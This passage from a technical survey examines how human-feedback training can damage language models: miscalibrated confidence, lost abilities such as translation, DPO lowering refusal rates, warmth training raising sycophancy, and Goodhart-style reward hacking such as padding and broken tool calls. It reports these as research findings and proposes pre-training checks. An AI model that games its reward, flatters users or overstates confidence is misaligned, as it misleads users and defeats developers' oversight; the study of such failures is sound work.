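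Part of the overconfidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. The model's stated confidence was on average 18 percentage points higher when an answer appeared as its own reply than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. Moving the answer to the user's message lowered the calibration error by 0.18 on average without retraining.

A model's internal activity may also contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that one direction in models' internal activity carries well-calibrated information about accuracy, and another, almost unrelated direction carries stated confidence. Adjusting activity along the second direction to match the accuracy information read from the first made stated confidence much better calibrated.

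### Making misplaced confidence costly

Calibration suffers when the training signal ranks answers without penalizing misplaced confidence. A record that raters preferred one response to another doesn't show whether the preferred response should have expressed 70% or 99% confidence. Automatic checks have the same gap if they score only whether the answer is right.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary tests reward guessing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting uncertainty scores nothing. If a wrong answer lost 3 points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded 75%. Kalai and colleagues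 want developers to change the scoring of the benchmarks that dominate public rankings, because adding a few separate tests of honesty would leave the incentive to guess in place.

A single penalty teaches a model when to answer, but not how to report its exact confidence. For that, developers can use a proper scoring rule, a penalty whose average is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. One example is the Brier score, (q − a)², where q is the stated confidence and a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the average penalty is

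p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the best choice is q = p. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, stating 70% gives an average loss of 0.21, and stating 100% gives 0.30. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) connects this rule to penalties for guessing by averaging the reward over every threshold at which a user might want an answer, which produces a Brier-type score.

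Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model with the reward a − (q − a)², where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. For an answer with probability p of being right, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². With honest confidence (q = p) this equals p², so the model does best with the answer most likely to be right. Some other proper scoring rules can favor a deliberately wrong answer. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right gets 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, even with honest confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0.

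Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: error | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
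| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the correctness reward, calibration error fell on HotpotQA because accuracy rose toward the model's high confidence. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and calibration error rose. Adding the Brier score to the reward almost eliminated the error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about 1 point. On the other datasets, it halved the error compared with the untrained model.

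A similar penalty can correct the probabilities a model assigns to its answers. For a model that chooses among fixed options, *SanSi* (2026) subtracts the probability the model gave its answer from the usual reward of 1 or 0. In the first example, the most probable answer has a probability of 0.945 but is right 70% of the time, so its average reward is 0.7 − 0.945 = −0.245 and training lowers its probability. At 0.7, the average reward is zero and training stops lowering the probability. Across three training runs, this method gave calibration errors of 0.064 to 0.093, compared with 0.079 to 0.100 for supervised training, with similar accuracy.

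These methods require labels showing whether each answer was right. A rater who can't check an answer can't provide that label, so the methods are hard to apply to open-ended advice and writing, where developers rely most on human judgement.

Even when the correct answers are known, a scoring rule can only reinforce confidence levels that the model sometimes states. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models' stated confidence stayed bunched around a few values throughout reinforcement learning, even though the reward penalised miscalibration. A short stage of supervised training beforehand spread out the stated values and improved calibration with all five reinforcement learning methods tested, without lowering accuracy.

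## Damage to abilities that the feedback never rated

Training a model on people's choices between answers to everyday requests can change how well it translates French, even though those people didn't judge its translations. This can happen because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt.

Suppose one parameter adds the same amount to a model's log-odds of complying with any request, and raters judge only its responses to harmless requests. If training increases that amount by 2, compliance with harmless requests rises from the base model's 95% to 99.3%, while compliance with requests to reveal someone's private phone number rises from 20% to 65%.

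A KL penalty gives little protection here, because developers usually measure it on the training prompts. The model has moved only 0.03 nats on those prompts, but 0.47 on the privacy requests. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that such a penalty prevents forgetting only if the new prompts are close enough to the old ones, and proves that the KL divergence on an old task's prompts limits how far performance on that task can fall. For scores between 0 and 1, a standard inequality limits the fall in the average to √(KL/2), so 0.02 nats allows a fall of at most 10 percentage points. To enforce such a limit, developers need prompts from every task they want to protect. A tight limit on total movement would also protect the old tasks, but it would leave less room to improve the answers that people did rate.

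This damage can come from the content of the feedback or from the training method. If raters reward compliance even when complying is wrong, a more efficient algorithm makes the damage worse. If the raters' judgements are sound but training disturbs other abilities, a different algorithm or some extra data may prevent the damage. Researchers can tell the two causes apart by changing either the feedback or the training method and keeping the other fixed.

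### The alignment tax and its repairs

Researchers call a loss of ability caused by preference training an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues measured it in their 175-billion-parameter models, giving each model a few solved examples before most questions:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT alone | SFT and RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
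| Reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The mixed-in text worked better than a stronger KL penalty. When Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty to 100 times its usual weight on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the two reading scores still did not recover, and the learned reward fell sharply.

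Mixing in pretraining text did not fully repair the damage. Without solved examples in the prompt, the DROP score still fell from 27.5 for GPT-3 to 15.2, and SFT alone had already lowered it to 15.8. Some of this decline may come from a change of style, because the score measures how many words an answer shares with a short reference answer, and a correct answer in a full sentence loses points.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared several other repairs. They repeatedly fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on the highest-scoring of its own responses, using a reward based on HH-RLHF. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common-sense reasoning improved and then declined. Stopping early, penalising changes to the parameters and restricting which changes were possible all reduced the losses, but they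 also reduced the reward. The best trade-off usually came from averaging the model's parameters:

final parameters = (1 − α) × parameters before RLHF + α × parameters after RLHF

A developer can try different values of α without further training. Averaging also beat mixing in pretraining text on two of three tests, even when the mix contained four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. That was still only about 0.01% of all the pretraining text, which may explain why it protected so little.

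### Whether the tax persists

An average score can hide forgetting. A model that answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly before and after training may have lost 100 answers and gained 100 others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore counted losses and gains separately, then subtracted the number that lucky guesses would produce. For questions with k options, they estimate the share of answers lost by chance as

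(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

With four options and 70% accuracy both times, this is 3%, so about 70 of the 100 losses are real.

One study tested almost 30 combinations of model and training method on 12 public benchmarks. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, with the largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge, but it clearly improved performance in mathematics. Larger models forgot less. The losses were much smaller than earlier research on forgetting suggested, but merging models did not reliably prevent them, despite Lin and colleagues' results with averaging.

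A model that stops giving a correct answer may still contain the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues describe models specialised for programming that might answer a question about a US president and then continue with code, which makes the answer hard to extract. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites work that found that part of the apparent forgetting could be reversed, and that freezing the model's bottom layers largely prevented such forgetting.

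Harmon and colleagues did not isolate the effect of preference training. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT and DPO on seven open models with 4 to 80 billion parameters, using legal and medical data. SFT caused the largest losses. DPO caused smaller ones, and when applied after SFT, it restored some of what SFT had removed. Standard benchmarks missed much of the damage. After training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a knowledge test and 0.7% higher on an instruction-following test, but 16.4% lower on multilingual tests. Keeping a model closer to its original state reduced forgetting but also reduced what the model gained from training.

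This loss of ability therefore persists in recent open models, but preference training does not appear to be its main cause. Thede and colleagues started from models that had already been through instruction tuning, so their results describe what a finished model loses when it is adapted further. Neither study tested a leading commercial model.

How much a model forgets also depends on whether it trains on its own responses. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared four methods on science questions. Two used responses the model generated during training, and two used a fixed dataset. The first two reached the same accuracy as the others with a much smaller KL divergence from the base model, whether or not they also trained on bad examples. In that paper's experiments, KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship. The correlation between KL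 divergence and forgetting on other tasks was 0.52, which accounts for only about 27% of the variation.

### When correct labels make the preferred answer less likely

DPO can do harm even on the prompts in its training data and when every label is correct. It trains the model to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Both responses can become less likely during this training, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. The lost probability goes to responses that nobody compared. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024).

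Suppose a model can answer "No", "Never" or "Yes", and raters prefer "No" to "Never". Training can adjust only one internal number, which measures how negative the answer should be. Raising it by 1 adds 2 to the log-score of "No", adds 3 to that of "Never" and subtracts 2 from that of "Yes". To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", training has to lower the number:

| Answer | Before | Number lowered by 0.5 | Number lowered by 1 |
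|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 85% | 66% | 24% |
| Never (rejected) | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| Yes (not compared) | 5% | 29% | 75% |

"No" was 8.5 times as likely as "Never" at the start and is 23 times as likely at the end, so the loss has fallen as intended. But the model now usually answers "Yes", because "No" and "Never" are so alike that the difference between them points towards "Yes". A real model has thousands of such numbers, but Razin and colleagues prove that similar responses have the same effect in real models.

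Researchers observed this effect in practice by training small models on one prompt at a time. When they taught a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No", averaged over ten runs, fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

They then used DPO to teach two chatbots to refuse unsafe requests. Each chatbot wrote two responses to every request, and a refusal always counted as better than compliance. The chatbots already refused most requests, so in more than 70% of pairs both responses were refusals.

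| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and refusals fell by similar amounts on new prompts. When both responses were of the same type, a separate reward model chose the winner. Choosing the winner at random gave similar results, so the reward model's preferences did not cause the drop.

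Razin and colleagues prevented the drop, and raised refusal rates, by keeping only the 5% of pairs whose two responses had the least similar internal representations in the model. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but with more than that, refusal rates fell again, so adding correctly labelled data made the model worse. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards the preferred response, also prevented the drop but raised refusals less than filtering did. In ordinary instruction following, where DPO usually improves models, the displaced probability probably goes mostly to responses that are just as good.

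### General preferences and trustworthiness

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested whether preferences for generally helpful and harmless answers also make a model trustworthy in more specific ways. They trained four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred responses through SFT and then went through either PPO or DPO. The table gives average changes relative to the pretrained models:

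| Property | Measure | Change | Main stage responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Most toxic of five continuations | No clear change | – |
| Stereotypes | Agreement with 1,152 biased statements | +150% | SFT |
| Ethics | Failure to recognise 983 wrong actions | −31% | SFT, then PPO or DPO |
| Truthfulness | Accuracy on questions about misconceptions | −25% | SFT |
| Privacy | Revealing information the user called private | +12% | PPO and DPO |

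Only ethics clearly improved, with the failure rate falling from 56.8% to 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. Even this result is doubtful. The ethics test asked whether an action was wrong, and every action was, so the correct answer was always "yes". In the stereotype test, "yes" was always the biased answer. A model that only learned to say yes more often would therefore seem to improve on ethics and get worse on stereotypes. Li and colleagues suggest that sycophancy explains the stereotype result.

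The preference data can raise a model's toxicity at one stage of training and lower it at the next. A toxicity detector flagged 5.7% of the preferred responses and 8.6% of the rejected ones. Training the model to imitate the preferred responses therefore teaches it some toxicity, and training it to favor them over the rejected ones then reduces that toxicity.

RLHF doesn't always make a model less truthful. On open-ended questions from the same test, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers 69% of the time, compared with 25% for GPT-3. OpenAI had told its labellers to reward epistemic humility. The models and the form of the test also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that the instructions made the difference.

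To trace the changes to particular training examples, Li and colleagues estimated how the loss on a test response would change if one training example counted slightly more:

influence = −(gradient of test loss)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of training loss)

A gradient shows how the loss responds to a small change in each parameter, and H is the matrix of the training loss's second derivatives. The influence is strongly negative when learning the training example also makes the test response more likely. For a language model, H is far too large to invert, so the paper uses an approximation. It also uses a different training loss for each stage, including the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss for PPO.

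The researchers scored examples they had picked out as likely to be harmful, and the results mostly matched their expectations. They propose removing such examples from the data but report no test of whether a model trained without them does better.

### Training for warmth

Training a model to use a style that people value can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses in a warmer style while keeping their content. They fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten responses and compared each with its original version.

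| Questions | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |
| Average of all questions | 7.4 |
| Same questions, user expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| Same questions, user states a false belief | 11.0 |

The original models were wrong on 4–35% of questions, depending on the test, so these are large increases. (The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is more than the average for any of the four tests.)

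Several controls suggest that the warm style was responsible. Fine-tuning three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style raised their error rates by at most 3 points and lowered them by as much as 13, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the errors. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 7.0 points. They also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Instructing a model to be warm, without training, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

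No raters took part in this training. If people prefer warm answers, preference training could push a model in the same direction, but the experiment did not test that. The warm style also included validating language, so the models may have learned to affirm users' beliefs from the examples themselves, rather than as a side effect of friendliness. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on responses that disagree warmly, such as those of skilled therapists, but it is not yet known whether this would preserve both warmth and accuracy.

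## Can one account predict when feedback helps and when it hurts?

Developers have no single account that covers all the failures described so far, from flattery to worse translation from French, and lets them predict before any training whether a new signal will raise or lower true utility. Several accounts work for particular kinds of failure, and they differ mainly in how much a developer has to know already.

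### The covariance rule needs a trait that someone can measure

The covariance rule predicts whether a little more optimisation will make a trait more common. It works well for traits a developer can detect, as it did for sycophancy in Shapira and colleagues' best-of-N tests.

Developers can't measure true utility on every response. If they could, they would train on it directly. Carefully judging a sample of responses can reveal whether true utility has a positive or negative covariance with the reward for the base model, but that sign can change during training. Developers also have to think of a trait before they can measure it, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update.

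### A benchmark under which feedback cannot hurt on average

Another approach is to work out what an ideal learner would do with the feedback. Let D be all the data the developer has, and suppose that the learned reward of each response equals its expected true utility given those data:

r(y) = E[U(y) | D]

Training uses D to choose a model π. Given D, the expected true utility of that model is the sum over responses of π(y) × E[U(y) | D], which is exactly its average learned reward. Aouad and colleagues use this step in an appendix. The same equation holds for the base model π₀, which ignores D. If training picks the model with the highest average reward from any set that includes π₀, then

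average r under π ≥ average r under π₀

and so the expected true utility of π is at least as high as that of the base model. With a KL penalty, the optimum must also earn back its penalty, so the expected gain is at least KL(π ‖ π₀)/β. Stronger optimisation can't hurt either, because average reward never falls as β grows.

This guarantee holds however few or noisy the judgements are, but only if the developer interprets them correctly. Suppose true utility follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each response's raw score is its utility plus independent error. A familiar response scores 1.5 with an error variance of 1, so its expected utility is 1.5 × 1/(1 + 1) = 0.75. An unfamiliar response scores 3 with an error variance of 9, so its expected utility is 3 × 1/(1 + 9) = 0.3. The ideal learner picks the familiar response. A developer who assumes an error variance of 1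 for both calculates an expected utility of 1.5 for the unfamiliar response and picks it instead.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, suggested that Bayesian reasoning could overcome random error in a measure. Demski withdrew that claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). The claim assumes that the learner's probabilities are correct, or at least that one of its hypotheses is true. If none is true, the learner may keep overestimating some responses however much data it sees. Checking past estimates against outcomes can correct common errors, but not errors at extreme scores that have rarely occurred before.

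Demski also argues that spreading belief over many hypotheses offers limited protection. Suppose a learner gives 40% of its belief to the correct account of what people want and 60% to mistaken ones. An action that gains 1 point under the mistaken accounts and loses 1 under the correct one has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the learner takes it. A reply to the post points out that the danger is smaller if losing anything important would be very bad according to people's real values. If the action loses 10 points under the correct account, its expected value is −3.4 and the learner rejects it.

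In practice, no developer has the ideal beliefs. *AISC team report*, from the AI Safety Camp research programme, adds that the best-looking actions usually differ greatly from those the designers have data about. The choice then depends heavily on prior beliefs about how reliable the reward is.

### Four ways to fall short of the benchmark

The proof assumes that the learned reward equals expected utility, both for the kinds of response that raters judged and for the new kinds that training produces. It also assumes that the goal is an average over individual responses, and that training finds a model that does at least as well as the base model on the training objective. If feedback makes a model worse on average, at least one of these assumptions must be false.

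| What goes wrong | Failures of this kind |
|---|---|
| The developer has a wrong model of the raters | Raters who trust a confident tone, like agreement or familiar text, miss hidden errors or judge advice too early; users who reward manipulation or leave hearts when saying goodbye; praise that depends on the learner's progress; majorities that care little |
| The reward is wrong on responses that training reaches | Overoptimisation; jargon and length that raters barely favoured; high stated confidence; quantities missing from the reward; broken tool calls and needless questions from Cursor's Composer |
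| The goal is a property of the whole distribution | Loss of variety under a correct reward; answer probabilities that no longer match accuracy |
| Training misses its own optimum | DPO that makes the preferred answer less likely; collapse onto one of two equally rewarded outputs; sudden decline in continuous training; loss of abilities that nobody rated |

Some of these failures don't fit the table well. When raters can't see everything, their beliefs may be accurate for the base model but become wrong as training changes its behaviour, so both of the first two rows apply. The reversal of a unanimous preference occurs with honest raters and familiar responses, because the reward formula is too simple to fit the raters' choices. When the majority has only a weak preference, whether training did harm depends on how one compares utility between people.

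Training on feedback can also damage abilities that nobody rated, such as translation. The training objective may not include prompts that use those abilities, so a model can reach the objective's optimum and still translate worse. The exponential formula doesn't account for this damage, because if training followed it separately for every prompt, the model would keep its old answers to prompts without feedback.

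OLMo 3's tendency to back down when challenged is also hard to match to a row, because it came from preference pairs that rarely showed it. The second row is the closest. The benchmark does not cover harm from supervised fine-tuning, such as the errors of models trained to be warm, because that method imitates examples and involves no learned reward.

Sorting failures this way helps a developer choose a remedy, but it doesn't predict harm. A condition can fail without causing harm, for example when the raters' bias is unrelated to quality and optimisation is weak.

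### Goodhart's law describes mechanisms

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually put as the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms behind it:

| Type | Mechanism | Example from human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure is the goal plus random error, so high scores are partly luck | A top-scoring response is good, but less good than its score |
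| Extremal | Selection reaches cases where the usual relation between measure and goal breaks down | A reward model overrates text unlike anything raters judged |
| Causal | Changing the measure does not change the goal | Experts use jargon, but adding jargon does not add expertise |
| Adversarial | Someone with different aims exploits the measure | Raters misreport their preferences to change which answer wins |

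The adversarial type includes the "cobra effect", named after a story about colonial India in which a reward for dead cobras led people to breed them. Composer's broken tool calls resemble it because the reward itself created the incentive to make them.

Manheim and Garrabrant present these types as a categorisation and note that they often occur together. Measurements may not distinguish between them. For example, if good answers tend to be long because they are informative, a reward model may learn to favour length itself. This is causal Goodhart, but Gao and colleagues expected it to look like the regressional type in their experiments. They also thought their 2022 models were too weak to use adversarial strategies, and warned that their formulas might fail for models that could manipulate the reward. Only the regressional type is unavoidable with an imperfect measure, and on its own it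 rarely turns a gain into a loss.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They predict which form applies from how common extreme gaps between the measure and the goal are. To use this prediction, a developer would have to know how often such gaps occur, and ordinary responses provide little evidence of this.

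Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking proposes a more recent account, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, an evaluation compresses a rich goal into a limited signal, optimisation amplifies the signal's mistakes, and the model and its evaluator then adapt to each other. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that compression alone doesn't make reward hacking inevitable, because a single score can rank the answers to a particular task perfectly. This account also describes how harm arises but doesn't predict when it will.

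### An economic account

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) asks whether developers should build preferences into a model or keep the model general and apply preferences when choosing among its outputs. The main theorems cover predictions of a yes-or-no outcome, not whole language models, but Gans analyses RLHF separately.

Its condition for a gain is that the reward of each response equals the probability q that the response is acceptable, and that the goal stays fixed. Training then raises the average q, and the share of responses with q above any given threshold never falls, because the training weight exp(β × q) increases with q and so favors responses above the threshold over those below it. This result is close to the Bayesian benchmark, but with stricter assumptions and a stronger conclusion.

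Gans predicts a "capability tax" if the goal changes after training. Suppose a cautious answer scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety, and a detailed answer scores 0.9 and 0.5. With 70% of the weight on safety, the cautious answer scores 0.81 overall and the detailed one 0.62, so a strongly optimised model gives only cautious answers. If a later use puts 80% of the weight on helpfulness, the cautious answer scores 0.66 and the detailed one 0.82, so the tax is 0.16.

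A tax of this kind doesn't show that feedback did harm, because Gans compares the trained model with an ideal chooser who knows the new weights and can pick any answer. If the base model gives the two answers equally often, it is worth 0.74 under the new weights, and training made it worse. But if half the base model's answers are worthless and the rest split evenly between these two, it is worth only 0.37, and training improved it even under the new weights. The tax is 0.16 in both cases.

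Gans also considers a misaligned reward, α × q + (1 − α) × s, where s is a feature that raters reward but users don't need. Training then multiplies the probability of each quality level q by

exp(α × β × q) × m(q)

and rescales the results. Here m(q) is the average of exp((1 − α) × β × s) among base responses of that quality. If s is independent of quality, m(q) is constant and training still helps. Harm requires m(q) to be larger at low quality, by enough to outweigh the first factor.

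Gans's example resembles the earlier one with the polished fabrication. The worst of three responses scores highest but makes up only 2% of the base model's output, so reward and acceptability still correlate at 0.88. Average acceptability rises from 0.74 to a peak of 0.86, then falls towards 0.4 as optimisation becomes very strong. To predict this, a developer would have to know how s varies with quality, which is as hard to find out as the covariance with true utility.

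Gans recommends selecting among a general model's outputs when goals may change, and optimising the model more gently when selection is too slow or costly. Selection keeps more options open, but if the reward is faulty, best-of-N can still pick the worst response.

A related paper, *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), offers an index that developers can calculate before deployment. It compares the weight the reward gives each aspect of quality with the weight the developer would give it. (The index is unrelated to the distortion ratio used for voting rules.) If the reward overweights user satisfaction relative to correctness, the index predicts sycophancy; if it overweights length, the index predicts padding. The index ranks the aspects reliably only if effort improves them all about equally well, and the developer must already know the right weights.

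### How the accounts compare

| Account | What a developer must know beforehand | What it predicts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance rule | Which trait matters and how to detect it | Whether a small step makes the trait more common | Traits nobody measures, later changes of sign, variety |
| Bayesian benchmark | How judgements relate to true utility, including for new kinds of response | No harm on average, at any optimisation strength | Whether a wrong belief will do harm, and how much |
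| Goodhart types | How the measure, the goal and the people involved affect one another | Which mechanisms are possible | When harm begins, how large it is, and failures of the training method |
| Economic account | Whether the reward matches quality and which goals will apply later | Gains with a correct reward and fixed goal; lost flexibility if goals change | Whether the model ends up worse than the base model |

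Every account depends on information about true utility that the feedback alone doesn't supply. In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues list the question of when optimising a proxy stays safe among the most important open problems in the statistics of RLHF. They also warn that a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't guarantee good results.

### Predictions made before training

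Researchers have nevertheless begun to predict particular side effects from the training data. *Predictive Data Debugging* (June 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a method that predicts which behaviours training on a preference dataset will strengthen or suppress. The method also traces those behaviours to the responsible data, so a developer can change the data before training. Goodfire reports that the predictions are accurate. According to Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, Goodfire tested the method on OLMo's open training pipeline, both to trace a known regression to its source and to look for changes that nobody had thought to check for.

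*From Data to Behavior* (2026) averages a base model's internal representations of candidate training data and adds that average to the model's internal activity while the model answers questions. Biases hidden in the data can then show up in the answers before the model is trained on that data. A short review, *Where do LLM values come from*, notes that relatively few studies try to predict behaviour, and that one method of predicting unintended behaviour works only if the type of behaviour is known in advance.

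Razin and colleagues' measure of the similarity between paired responses is a simpler warning sign for DPO, because a developer can calculate it before any preference training.

Harm is easier to find after training than to predict. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied a version of OLMo 2 that had learned during DPO to comply with some harmful requests it used to refuse. The researchers used probes, simple detectors applied to a model's internal activity, to find the training examples responsible. Removing those examples and retraining significantly reduced the behaviour.

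These methods predict or explain specific behaviours, and a person still has to decide whether each change is an improvement.

### Checks before adding a signal

A developer can test each of the benchmark's conditions on a small scale before adding a new signal. To check the model of the raters, the developer can collect the signal on a sample of base responses and have experts judge the same responses with more time, more information or knowledge of the outcome. The developer should compare responses to the same prompt. If the signal consistently differs from the experts' judgments in one direction, that suggests the raters share a bias. The sample must be large enough to include rare problems. To have a 95% chance of seeing a response that the base model gives 1% of the time, the developer needs about 300 draws.

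Next, the developer can imitate optimisation without training by combining the new signal with the existing rewards and applying best-of-N with increasing N. Experts who can't see the scores then rate the winning responses. If their ratings fall while the reward rises, optimisation has already gone too far. Repeating the test with several weights on the new signal shows how heavily it can be weighted before this happens. Best-of-64 moves the model at most about 3.2 nats, so a good result is only weak evidence about reinforcement learning that moves it much further.

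The developer can use the same base responses to forecast how common any detectable trait will be after training. Suppose 200 of 1,000 responses to a prompt agree with a false belief, and the average of exp(β × r) is 3 among those and 2 among the rest. The predicted share after training is 200 × 3 / (200 × 3 + 800 × 2), or 27%, up from 20%. The developer can check whether the reward responds to the trait itself by comparing pairs of answers that differ only in length, tone or agreement.

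Checking variety, calibration and unrated abilities requires a short trial run. The developer can sample the model many times on each prompt, compare its confidence with its accuracy, and test it on prompts unlike those in the feedback data, such as translation or requests for private information. With DPO, it's worth tracking the probability of the preferred responses as well as their lead over the rejected ones.

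*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, can help find gaps in such tests. It scores each aspect of quality by dividing its test coverage by that of the best-covered aspect, then subtracting the result from 1. If coverage is the number of tests, then ten tests of accuracy, five of tone and none of honesty give scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. The library can flag only aspects that someone has listed.

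Before the full run, the developer should choose at least one measure of quality that doesn't depend on the new signal, decide how large a drop would stop the release, and keep a copy of the current model to return to.
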